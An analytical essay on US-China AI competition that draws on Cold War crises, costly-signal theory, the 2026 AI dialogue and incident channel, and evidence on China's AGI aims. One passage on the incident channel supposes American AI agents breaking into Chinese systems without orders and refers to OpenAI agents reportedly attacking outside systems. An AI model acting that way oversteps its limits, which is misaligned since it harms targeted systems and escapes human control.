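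China's warnings were more credible in 1965 because it had carried out its threat in Korea. It also used a messenger the Americans trusted, and told them what it would not do as well as what it would. China then sent troops. Zhai (2014), in *Beijing and the Vietnam Conflict, 1964-1965*, counts more than 320,000 who served in North Vietnam between June 1965 and March 1968, mostly building roads and railways and firing at American aircraft. Beijing did not announce their presence but made little effort to hide them from American reconnaissance.

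The two cases also differ in how much the president would have to give up to heed China's warning. In 1950, Truman would have had to give up unifying Korea when it seemed days away. In 1965, Johnson did not want to invade North Vietnam or bomb China, so he had little to give up. The warning may have reinforced a decision he would have made anyway.

Heeding the first warning might not have kept China out of Korea. Chen Jian argued in an earlier book, *China's Road to the Korean War*, that Mao had reasons to fight well beyond border security, including his hopes for the revolution at home. If so, Acheson misread China's resolve, but stopping at the parallel might only have delayed war with China. The Chinese records are clearer for 1965. Zhai thinks an American invasion of North Vietnam would have carried a real danger of war with China, and that Johnson had learned the right lesson from Korea.

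### Why words alone are weak evidence

Zhou's warning in 1950 was clear and sincere, but China might have said the same thing if it had no intention of fighting, in the hope of stopping the Americans without a war.

Suppose an American analyst puts the chance that China will fight at 20 percent. China would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if it meant to fight and 0.7 if it did not. By Bayes' rule, a warning raises the analyst's estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.56), or about 24 percent. Suppose instead that China openly moves an army into North Korea. It would again do this with probability 0.9 if it meant to fight, but with probability only 0.2 if it were bluffing, because the move would risk the war it wanted to avoid. The estimate then rises from 20 percent to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16), or about 53 percent.

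A costly signal has to make a bluffer lose more than the bluff is worth, but still be worthwhile for a state that means what it says. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon described two ways to send such a signal. A state can sink costs by immediately spending resources it cannot recover, as China did by sending troops to North Vietnam. Or it can tie its hands by committing itself so publicly that it would suffer if it backed down.

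States preparing to fight often have a strong reason to hide the preparations that would make their warnings credible. If a Chinese army had marched openly into North Korea in October 1950, it might have convinced Truman that China would fight, but American aircraft would have bombed it on the road. China hid its troops, which gained it surprise but did not make its warning any more convincing. A government with a secret AI capability would face the same choice, since a demonstration that impressed a rival might also show the rival how to copy the capability or defend against it.

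### What each side got wrong over Cuba

In the spring of 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to secretly station nuclear missiles in Cuba. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government, which the United States had tried to overthrow the year before, and to make up for the Soviet weakness in long-range missiles that Gilpatric had just made public. Khrushchev planned to reveal the missiles in November and expected President Kennedy to put up with them, as he himself had put up with American missiles in Turkey.

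Kennedy warned in September that he would not accept offensive missiles in Cuba. He was trying to commit himself in advance, but he was too late, because Soviet ships were already carrying the missiles. On 19 September American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to take such a risk. They correctly saw that it was reckless, but wrongly assumed that Khrushchev could see this too. A U-2 photographed the launch sites on 14 October.

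Kennedy's military advisers wanted air strikes and then an invasion. He chose a naval blockade instead, announced it on 22 October, and gave Khrushchev time to think. Six days later Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove the American missiles from Turkey.

The invasion would have gone much worse than its planners supposed. American intelligence estimated that there were about 10,000 Soviet troops on the island, but there were more than 40,000. They had nearly 100 tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons. These were warheads for short-range rockets and coastal cruise missiles, and a few bombs. American aircraft had photographed some of the rocket launchers, but nobody in Washington knew that the nuclear warheads were there. McNamara found out in January 1992, when a retired Soviet general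 mentioned them at a conference in Havana.

Historians disagree about whether the Soviet commander ever had authority to use these weapons without asking Moscow. By 27 October he had explicit orders not to. Nobody knows whether his officers would have obeyed if American marines had been coming ashore and Soviet radios had been out of action. Because Khrushchev hid the weapons from the Americans, they could not deter an invasion, though they still made one more dangerous.

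Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev fully controlled his own forces. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot. Another U-2 strayed over Soviet territory the same day, and American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Each incident could have looked like a decision by the other side's leader. Kennedy thought Khrushchev might have ordered the shootdown as an escalation, but he did not retaliate.

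### Kennedy and *The Guns of August*

Earlier in 1962, Kennedy had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of the first weeks of the First World War. Tuchman described governments trapped by railway timetables and war plans that their generals told them they could not change. According to his brother Robert's memoir, Kennedy did not want anyone to write a similar book about the Cuban missile crisis.

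The president's advisers also drew other analogies. General Curtis LeMay told him that a blockade was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". Robert Kennedy compared a surprise air strike with Pearl Harbor. President Kennedy already distrusted confident military plans after the Bay of Pigs, so one cannot isolate the influence of Tuchman's book. Robert Kennedy also had an interest in presenting his brother as a thoughtful reader of history.

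Some of Kennedy's decisions do fit the lesson he took from 1914. He insisted that the American officers in charge of the missiles in Turkey receive new orders not to fire without his approval. He also let a Soviet tanker through the blockade to give Khrushchev more time. In both cases he was trying to keep routine military actions from starting a war that neither leader had chosen.

Tuchman's version of 1914 was already disputed. In 1961 the German historian Fritz Fischer had argued that Germany's leaders knowingly risked a great war, and that some of them wanted one. Historians still disagree about this. If Fischer was right, 1914 supports the deterrence model at least as well as the spiral model, and Kennedy drew the wrong lesson from it if he concluded that wars begin by accident. The advice to check one's own procedures was still good, even if Tuchman's account of 1914 was wrong.

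The 1914 analogy was less useful for predicting what Khrushchev would accept. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev, helped Kennedy with that. On 27 October he told Kennedy that Khrushchev might settle if he could say he had saved Cuba from invasion, and Thompson was right. Someone who invokes 1914 in an argument about AI can fairly ask which automated systems might act before a leader decides anything, but to say whether Chinese leaders would back down, they would need advice from someone who knows those leaders, or at least good evidence about Beijing.

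### What the hotline could do

Kennedy and Khrushchev had also found it hard to communicate quickly. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October took up to 12 hours to reach Washington, because Soviet officials delivered it to the American embassy and diplomats there had to translate and transmit it in parts. On the last day of the crisis, he broadcast his answer on the radio to save time.

In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which began working on 30 August. It was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular imagination. Written messages gave each side time to translate and made leaders less likely to say something careless.

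The hotline's value became clear in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why. Soviet forces in the Mediterranean could otherwise have taken them for an American attack on Egypt. The Soviet forces could also watch the aircraft and see that Johnson was telling the truth.

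The hotline helped less when a government wanted to deceive. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter used it to protest. Leonid Brezhnev's reply arrived quickly but falsely claimed that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, although Soviet soldiers had just killed its president.

A link is also useless if nobody answers. The United States and China have had a defence telephone line since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister and Beijing refused. Refusing a call can be a way to show anger, so a rival may be least willing to answer when a government most needs the line.

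### Signals that would mean something in AI

The most detailed attempt to apply this theory to AI is *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It adds two kinds of costly signal to those Fearon described.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public promise to test models |
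| Sunk costs | At the start, with no refund | Large public testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Over a long period | Regular accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though it can earn some back | Research on models that people can interpret |

A country's spending on testing facilities and on understanding its models would be weak evidence that it did not intend to race ahead, because a country that did would want both too. Accounting for its chips would be stronger evidence, because a secret project could not use chips declared for something else. But this would hold only if outsiders could check the accounts, and verifying AI is difficult.

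CSET's study also describes how Anthropic had a version of its Claude model ready in 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up competition. This hurt Anthropic, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won the public's attention. Few people received the signal of restraint, because most did not know the model existed. A government that quietly held back a dangerous model would have the same problem, and would have to reveal some of its capabilities to get credit for withholding it.

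Governments also send signals they don't intend. Ferguson thinks press reports in early 2026 "almost certainly" exaggerated the importance of AI in the American war against Iran, but almost certainly still frightened America's adversaries. A Chinese planner who read that AI had helped American forces hit more than 2,000 targets in four days could not easily tell how much AI had contributed. An American denial would not settle the question, because a country with a decisive new weapon might also deny having one.

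### Ferguson's atomic monopoly

In his June 2026 paper, Ferguson compares the American lead in AI to the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from August 1945 to August 1949. He thinks this lead could bring on a crisis over Taiwan as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis. He wants the United States and China to negotiate limits on AI now to avoid it.

Ferguson's evidence for a monopoly is Anthropic's Mythos model, which found a security flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system used for firewalls. He wrote that the United States would have such a model for at least six months while China did not. Anthropic estimated that others would match it within six to 18 months. The atomic monopoly lasted four years, and Stalin had no bomb during that time, whereas Chinese companies already had strong AI models. Ferguson admits that the analogy is imperfect. It best describes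 a short period in which one side could break into the other's computers more easily than the reverse.

From this he infers that Xi Jinping may fear an American attack and strike first. He considers the fear reasonable because he sees much less self-restraint in Washington today than under Truman. But Truman was restrained partly by a lack of means, since the United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946. Stalin also had more to fear from the American nuclear monopoly than Xi does from an AI lead of some months, yet he did not attack to end it.

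Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin in June 1948, during the American nuclear monopoly. American and British aircraft supplied the city for almost a year, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949, a few months before the first Soviet nuclear test. Berlin is a closer parallel than Cuba to the crisis Ferguson has in mind. It supports him in one respect, because a weaker power took a serious risk while its rival had the advantage, but it ended without a war.

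The crisis Ferguson expects could begin with China claiming the right to collect customs duties on goods entering Taiwan and challenging the United States to stop it. If the claim succeeded, Beijing might gain control over TSMC, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips. Ferguson believes that America's wars have left it short of munitions and that Xi will not wait for Taiwan's election in January 2028.

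A confrontation over Taiwan would resemble the Cuban crisis of 1962 in that two nuclear powers would face each other over an island, but their roles would be reversed. In the Caribbean, the United States had far stronger forces nearby and drew the line that Soviet ships had to decide whether to cross. Around Taiwan, China would draw the line close to its own coast, and an American president would be in Khrushchev's position, deciding whether to cross it. The comparison is therefore less reassuring for Washington than Americans usually find the story of Cuba, and it is little help in predicting what Beijing would do if the president did not turn back.

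The motive is also uncertain. If Chinese leaders wanted chips badly enough to risk a war, one might expect them to buy the chips already on sale. Yet AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent noted a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200. Ferguson could answer that buying from Nvidia would make China dependent on American permission, while holding Taiwan would not. But TSMC's factories need foreign machines, parts and engineers, so China could capture them without being able to run them for long. China wanted Taiwan long before AI became important, so chips could affect when a crisis happens without causing it.

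The Soviet example Ferguson draws on is the hardest test of his argument for early arms control. He notes that the Soviet Union was not ready to limit its strategic forces until it had caught up in the 1970s, but he thinks China should want limits now because it is behind and vulnerable. The Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, when it rejected the Baruch Plan. A country in that position may well fear that an agreement would keep it there.

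Two smaller agreements, the hotline and a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, came sooner, in 1963, when American strategic forces were still far ahead. The test ban required little trust, because instruments could detect an atmospheric test from far away, and it did not freeze the balance of forces. These examples suggest that unequal rivals can agree on matters where both can detect cheating and neither has to accept permanent inferiority.

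Ferguson's most practical proposal comes closer to that standard. He wants the United States and China to stop models as powerful as Mythos from spreading to everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union tried to do with nuclear weapons from the late 1960s. Both would be safer if criminals did not have such models. China would have to give up more, because its companies win customers with open-weight models. Ending their release would be an expensive and immediately visible signal, but also an ambiguous one. Belfield advised people worried about a secret sprint to watch for researchers who stop publishing, and from outside, an end to open-weight releases could look the same.

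### The 2026 dialogue and incident channel

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That prospect also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say little. China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

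Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The White House listed the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American passage on AI and the one on the website of China's State Council.

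| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Emergency link | A channel "for SI incidents" | A channel "for AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, not superintelligence as researchers use the term. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the name, but the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference may matter little, though a reader who saw only the American name could easily believe that the two powers had opened talks on superintelligence itself.

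Neither government's text defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and that it was unclear what would be serious enough to justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

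The comparison with the 1963 hotline is misleading because the AI channel has a different problem to solve. Kennedy and Khrushchev needed a faster way to communicate, but Trump and Xi can already reach each other within minutes if both are willing, and they met three times in 2026. A closer precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. It specified what officials had to report, which the two AI texts do not.

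An honest report about AI may also be hard to believe. Suppose a group of American AI agents breaks into Chinese computer systems without orders, much as agents at OpenAI attacked outside systems earlier in the year. Washington could use the channel to say that it was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. In 1967 Soviet forces could check Johnson's message by watching the American aircraft. Chinese engineers would need something similar, such as technical details that would let them find the agents and shut them out. Sharing those details might expose weaknesses in American systems or reveal how capable the agents were. Washington's willingness to take that risk would make its message credible, but the risk might also stop it from sending the message.

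Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the United States and China need a habit of talking before an emergency. Engineers who had exchanged small reports for years would have some record to judge a large one against. Routine contact would also give each government a few people who knew their counterparts, as Thompson knew Khrushchev.

The governments disagree about where such talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)). On 28 September a Chinese spokesman welcomed further exchanges but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). This disagreement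 need not block an emergency link, since the Soviet Union and the United States disagreed about far more when they installed theirs.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again, including on Chinese customers who rent computing power in other countries. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

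After the meeting, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account was vaguer. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xiong (2026) reported that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control and for more coordination on its security risks, but mentioned neither military decisions nor the incident channel. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

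Under CSET's classification, the pledge is an attempt to tie hands. It is a weak one because only the American side described it publicly, so Xi would lose little by ignoring it, and satellite images cannot show whether a human approved a strike. The pledge has a precedent in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Repeating such statements may help military officers on both sides who want to keep people in charge, even if it proves nothing to the other country.

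The September summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). If the memorandum leads to a line that Chinese officers will answer, it could matter more in a confrontation over Taiwan than the AI channel would. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the AI channel was working or that the November round of talks had taken place. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

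## What is known of China's AI aims

Belfield advised people not to join a sprint unless they were highly confident that a rival had already begun one. Whether that advice favours restraint today depends on what China is doing, as do the lessons of the other analogies in this debate. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) recalls that people in the AI industry have often told him they are not experts on China, then defended an American strategy that depends on what China will do.

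Chinese companies may be trying to build AGI, as American companies are, without the Chinese state running a crash programme to build it first. The companies' ambitions are easy to document, but there is much less evidence of a state programme.

### Official plans

China's main AI policy is the AI+ Initiative, which the country's cabinet, the State Council (2025), set out in August 2025. It sets targets of more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, with uses in factories, farms, schools, elder care and government offices. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the 2030 target as putting AI into 90 percent of the economy, but the State Council's figure covers only devices and agents. According to Transformer, the policy never mentions AGI or superintelligence.

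China has domestic reasons to stress adoption. VandeHei points out that its population has shrunk for four years in a row, youth unemployment is about 19 percent and domestic demand is weak. A government with those problems would want robots and cheap software whether or not it believed in superintelligence.

China's current Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, gives AI far more attention than the last one did. In DigiChina's forum of specialists, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) identifies the plan as the first major national policy document to mention AGI. However, the plan commits China only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term translates more literally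 as "general-purpose AI", which suggests breadth of use more than superhuman ability.

Both documents contain language that could suggest a sprint, but it is weak evidence of one, because governments also talk this way about industries they merely want to promote. The State Council called for faster breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. The Five-Year Plan also mentions such clusters and refers to winning the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. Chorzempa sees striking similarities with the American AI Action Plan, which also treats AI as crucial to strategic competition and calls for faster development and wider use.

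Announcements since then have kept the same emphasis. In late September 2026 the science minister listed the next major research projects, which included AI, chips and platforms for "AI scientists" (ChinaTechNews' *China Unveils Massive '15th Five-Year Plan' Strategy Targeting AI, Quantum Tech* (2026)). Automated scientists deserve some attention because they could speed up AI research. But the list also included nuclear fusion, crop breeding and deep-sea exploration, and a government would not normally present its most urgent project as one item among many. In November three agencies published a plan to rebuild telecommunications networks around AI applications (ChinaTechNews' *How China Is Building an 'Intelligent Internet,' Writing Global AI Rules* (2026)).

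Published plans are good evidence of what Beijing wants its ministries and provinces to do, because officials there have to act on them, but they are not a reliable guide to anything Beijing wants to hide.

### Money and computing power

China had 2,185 exaflops (quintillion calculations per second) of computing capacity for AI at the end of June 2026, according to an official figure in Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). If the figure is for calculations at 16-bit precision, a common convention for AI, this is roughly the capacity of 2.2 million Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022.

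A sprint depends more on how much of this capacity one project could use at once. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium explains in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often with little regard for demand, and that many state bodies run their own small installations. To address this, the Five-Year Plan calls for a national network that sends work to underused machines. This makes better use of scarce chips, but it spreads them among many users, whereas a sprint would reserve them for a few. Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise computing power, which it considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI.

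Chinese developers also spend much less than American ones. Transformer reported that Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company, had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* puts the spending commitments of American technology companies at more than $500 billion a year.

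The spending gap is weaker evidence of China's aims than it looks, because Chinese companies cannot buy all the chips they want. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, one speaker quoted the head of DeepSeek as saying that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. A company's accounts would look much the same whether it was content to follow or would spend ten times as much if it could. The lack of centralisation is better evidence of intentions, since Beijing could pool the chips China already has. Chris McGuire argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that total computing power matters most and that large numbers of worse chips can, up to a point, make up for their lower quality.

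### What company founders want

The best evidence that China is aiming for AGI comes from its companies. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, showed his devotion to building AGI. Moonshot says its goals are AGI and globalisation. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* called Alibaba the first established Chinese technology giant to invoke the idea explicitly.

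By late 2026 some Chinese firms were also talking about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the general idea "a very plain" one. Chorzempa told Thompson that, unusually among specialists, he believes Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people think. He added that these firms see themselves as fast followers and expect to build on American solutions to the hard problems of safety and security.

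Some of this is salesmanship. Wu runs a company that rents out computing power, and its share price rose to historic levels after his speech. Liang's remarks are better evidence because he did not expect the public to read them, though large ambitions also appeal to investors.

Chinese researchers may not mean the same thing by AGI either. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that they tend to think human-level intelligence requires interaction with the physical world, and that they put less faith in a sudden intelligence explosion driven by software. Zhu Songchun, who heads an AGI institute in Beijing, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both hold that true AGI needs a body. If the Chinese government acted on this view, its sprint might be a programme to build and train robots, and an American analyst who watched only data centres could miss it. Such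 a sprint would also be hard to tell from ordinary industrial demand, because an ageing manufacturing country would buy robots anyway, and more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China.

### The security services and the Party press

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Chen began with political security, including the danger that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. Chen wanted stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more Chinese technology, but not slower development. Lee concludes that Americans debate safety versus speed, while Chinese officials mostly debate control versus speed. A security minister who thought superintelligence was about to decide the balance of power would probably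 have given it more prominence, even in a public essay.

China made "intelligentised" warfare a formal objective in 2019, and Janes reports that the new Five-Year Plan prioritises it, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. This is good evidence of military competition in AI, but drones and targeting software do not require superintelligence, and an army would want them whatever the Party leadership thought about AGI.

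Official publications have recently started to discuss superintelligence. In February 2026 China Daily published an interview in which the researcher Zeng Yi asked what would happen if a superintelligence were "super-malevolent". In mid-November an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflicted with human expectations and threatened human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown. Some readers take it as the journal's own view.

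Leaders who come to believe in an intelligence explosion may try to prevent one or to make sure it happens in their own country first. Szilard, for example, began lobbying for an American bomb because he feared what a bomb could do. Chinese officials also seem fairly confident that they could control a dangerous system. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might shut the system down, black out the internet and detain the people responsible. A government that confident has little reason to hold back if it later decides that superintelligence is worth having.

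Evidence about China's present AI aims may not stay valid for long, because Chinese policymakers have changed their minds about a major scientific question before. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that they did not always take climate change seriously and reached a turning point in the late 2000s.

### The distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. It is a common technique and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products.

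The American and Chinese governments disagree about whether distilling US models is wrong. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), reported that Chinese officials in talks in July had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason China had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

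Even if the accusation is entirely true, it does not show that China is sprinting towards superintelligence. A company would distil a better model whether it had orders to reach superintelligence or only wanted to sell a cheap model. Distillation is also better suited to following than to overtaking, because the American model's answers contain only what it can already do. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese developers who depend on distillation would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. This would no longer hold if Chinese models became good enough to improve themselves.

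Beijing kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chip while they were short of computing power. A government in a hurry to reach superintelligence would want every good chip it could get, so Beijing evidently cared more that year about building up Chinese chipmakers than about training larger models. This inference has limits, because Chinese companies can also get advanced chips by renting them abroad or through smugglers. Beijing may also be preparing for a long race, in which dependence on American chips would be a weakness.

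### The possibility of secret work

None of this rules out a hidden project. A laboratory with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would use less than 5 percent of China's declared capacity, and outsiders could easily mistake it for a commercial data centre. Chinese companies do not publish everything they do. According to Lee, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for extreme risks without releasing the results.

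Rendall and colleagues answer that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are still missing. Chinese companies have kept publishing strong models since the paper appeared in October 2026. A secret project would also need some of the few hundred people who know how to train the best models, and their employers and colleagues would notice if they disappeared. That argument has less force against a small project, but a small project would have trouble overtaking the Americans.

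Anyone who suspects a secret Chinese sprint in AI should decide in advance what evidence would count against it. Otherwise they may repeat the US Air Force's mistake of treating a lack of evidence for Soviet missiles as a sign of good concealment.

### How American companies promoted the race

The claim that China is sprinting towards AGI predates most of the evidence for it. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One of the officials later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The New Yorker reported the story. Yi-Ling Liu retells it in a Transformer article based largely on *When the chips are down* (2026), her study with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim.

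The four researchers trace how technology companies used the race to argue for policies that suited them:

- **Military contracts.** Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.
- **Lighter regulation.** In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".
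- **Public support for building.** OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan, including in its arguments for data centres and for looser copyright rules.

Anthropic and Nvidia agree that America is in an AI race with China, but they disagree about how to win it, and each favours an approach that would also help its own business. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, wants tighter controls on chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, replies that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

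In a separate work quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But an interested party can still be right. In 1961 the American army and navy wanted low estimates of Soviet missiles to help their own budgets, and the low estimates were correct. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in AI shortly after publishing his warning about China, but someone who sincerely believed the warning might have done the same. Liu herself accepts that some advocates of the race have legitimate concerns.

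A company's interest makes its word less reliable, since it would probably warn about China whether or not China was racing. Any other evidence it offers has to be judged on its merits. Altman seems to have had little such evidence in 2017. The statements by Liang, Wu and others came years later and from Chinese sources, so the research on American lobbying does not discredit them. That research explains how Washington came to believe in a race, but it does not show what Beijing has decided since.

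### How Chinese writers read the United States

Chinese state media usually describe American policy as containment. Liu and Widder cite an article from Xinhua's website that accused Washington of trying to "strangle" China's industrial development with chip controls. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that talks about AI safety could be another attempt to hold China back. An industry analyst in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) called AI a "core sovereignty capability" and said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American firms.

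Other Chinese writers think the United States is wasting money on AI. The scholar Jiang Yuhao argued that AI had done little for American productivity outside the technology sector, and that President Trump's new name for it would not help (ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026)). In *China's AI Strategy*, Di expects the American "AI bubble" to burst. China can wait if these writers are right, and needs its own chips if the United States is trying to hold it back, but neither view requires China to rush.

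American statements can also weaken people in China who want more caution. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in summer 2025, just as Washington released the AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for those arguing for safety rules in China.

Americans argue from particular episodes of the Cold War, but Chinese commentators more often use "Cold War" as a general name for American behaviour. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, state media dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook" without comparing it to any one crisis. Chinese comparisons draw on China's own history and on earlier technologies. Di's essay takes its subtitle, "Encircling the Cities From the Countryside", from Mao's strategy in the Chinese civil war, in which a weaker force avoided the enemy's strongholds and built up its strength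 around them. China's planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. If officials think AI is like electricity, they will worry more about how widely China uses it than about who reaches a particular level first.

Chinese state media have also published an argument close to the spiral model. Edemilson Paraná, writing in Beijing Review, describes a "technological security dilemma" in which American restrictions drive China towards self-reliance and Chinese progress then seems to justify more restrictions (*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026)). The argument may be right, even though it suits Beijing to have the restrictions look self-defeating.

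A Chinese analyst who applied the tests in this section to the United States could find the result alarming. American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, their leaders openly aim at superintelligence, and the president has used the word in official documents. By a strict definition the United States is not sprinting, because the state has not taken over the companies' chips or merged their laboratories, but that distinction may not seem very important in Beijing.

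### How to recognise a sprint

Founders' speeches, test scores and new data centres get most of the attention, but they would look much the same whether China was in a sprint or following ordinary industrial policy. The observations in the table should differ more between the two cases.

| What to watch | Ordinary industrial policy | Sprint | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Many users share it | A few projects take most of it from everyone else | Spread widely |
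| Foreign chips | Beijing limits imports to help Chinese makers | Beijing buys all it can get | H200 held back |
| Engineers | Companies compete for them | The state gathers rivals' best people in one team | Companies compete |
| Publication | Each company decides for business reasons | Competing companies stop at about the same time | Strong open-weight models still appear |
| Censorship rules | They bind every developer | A favoured laboratory escapes them | Still a major constraint |
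| Money | It follows customers and official targets | It pays for huge training runs with no product in view | Mostly commercial |

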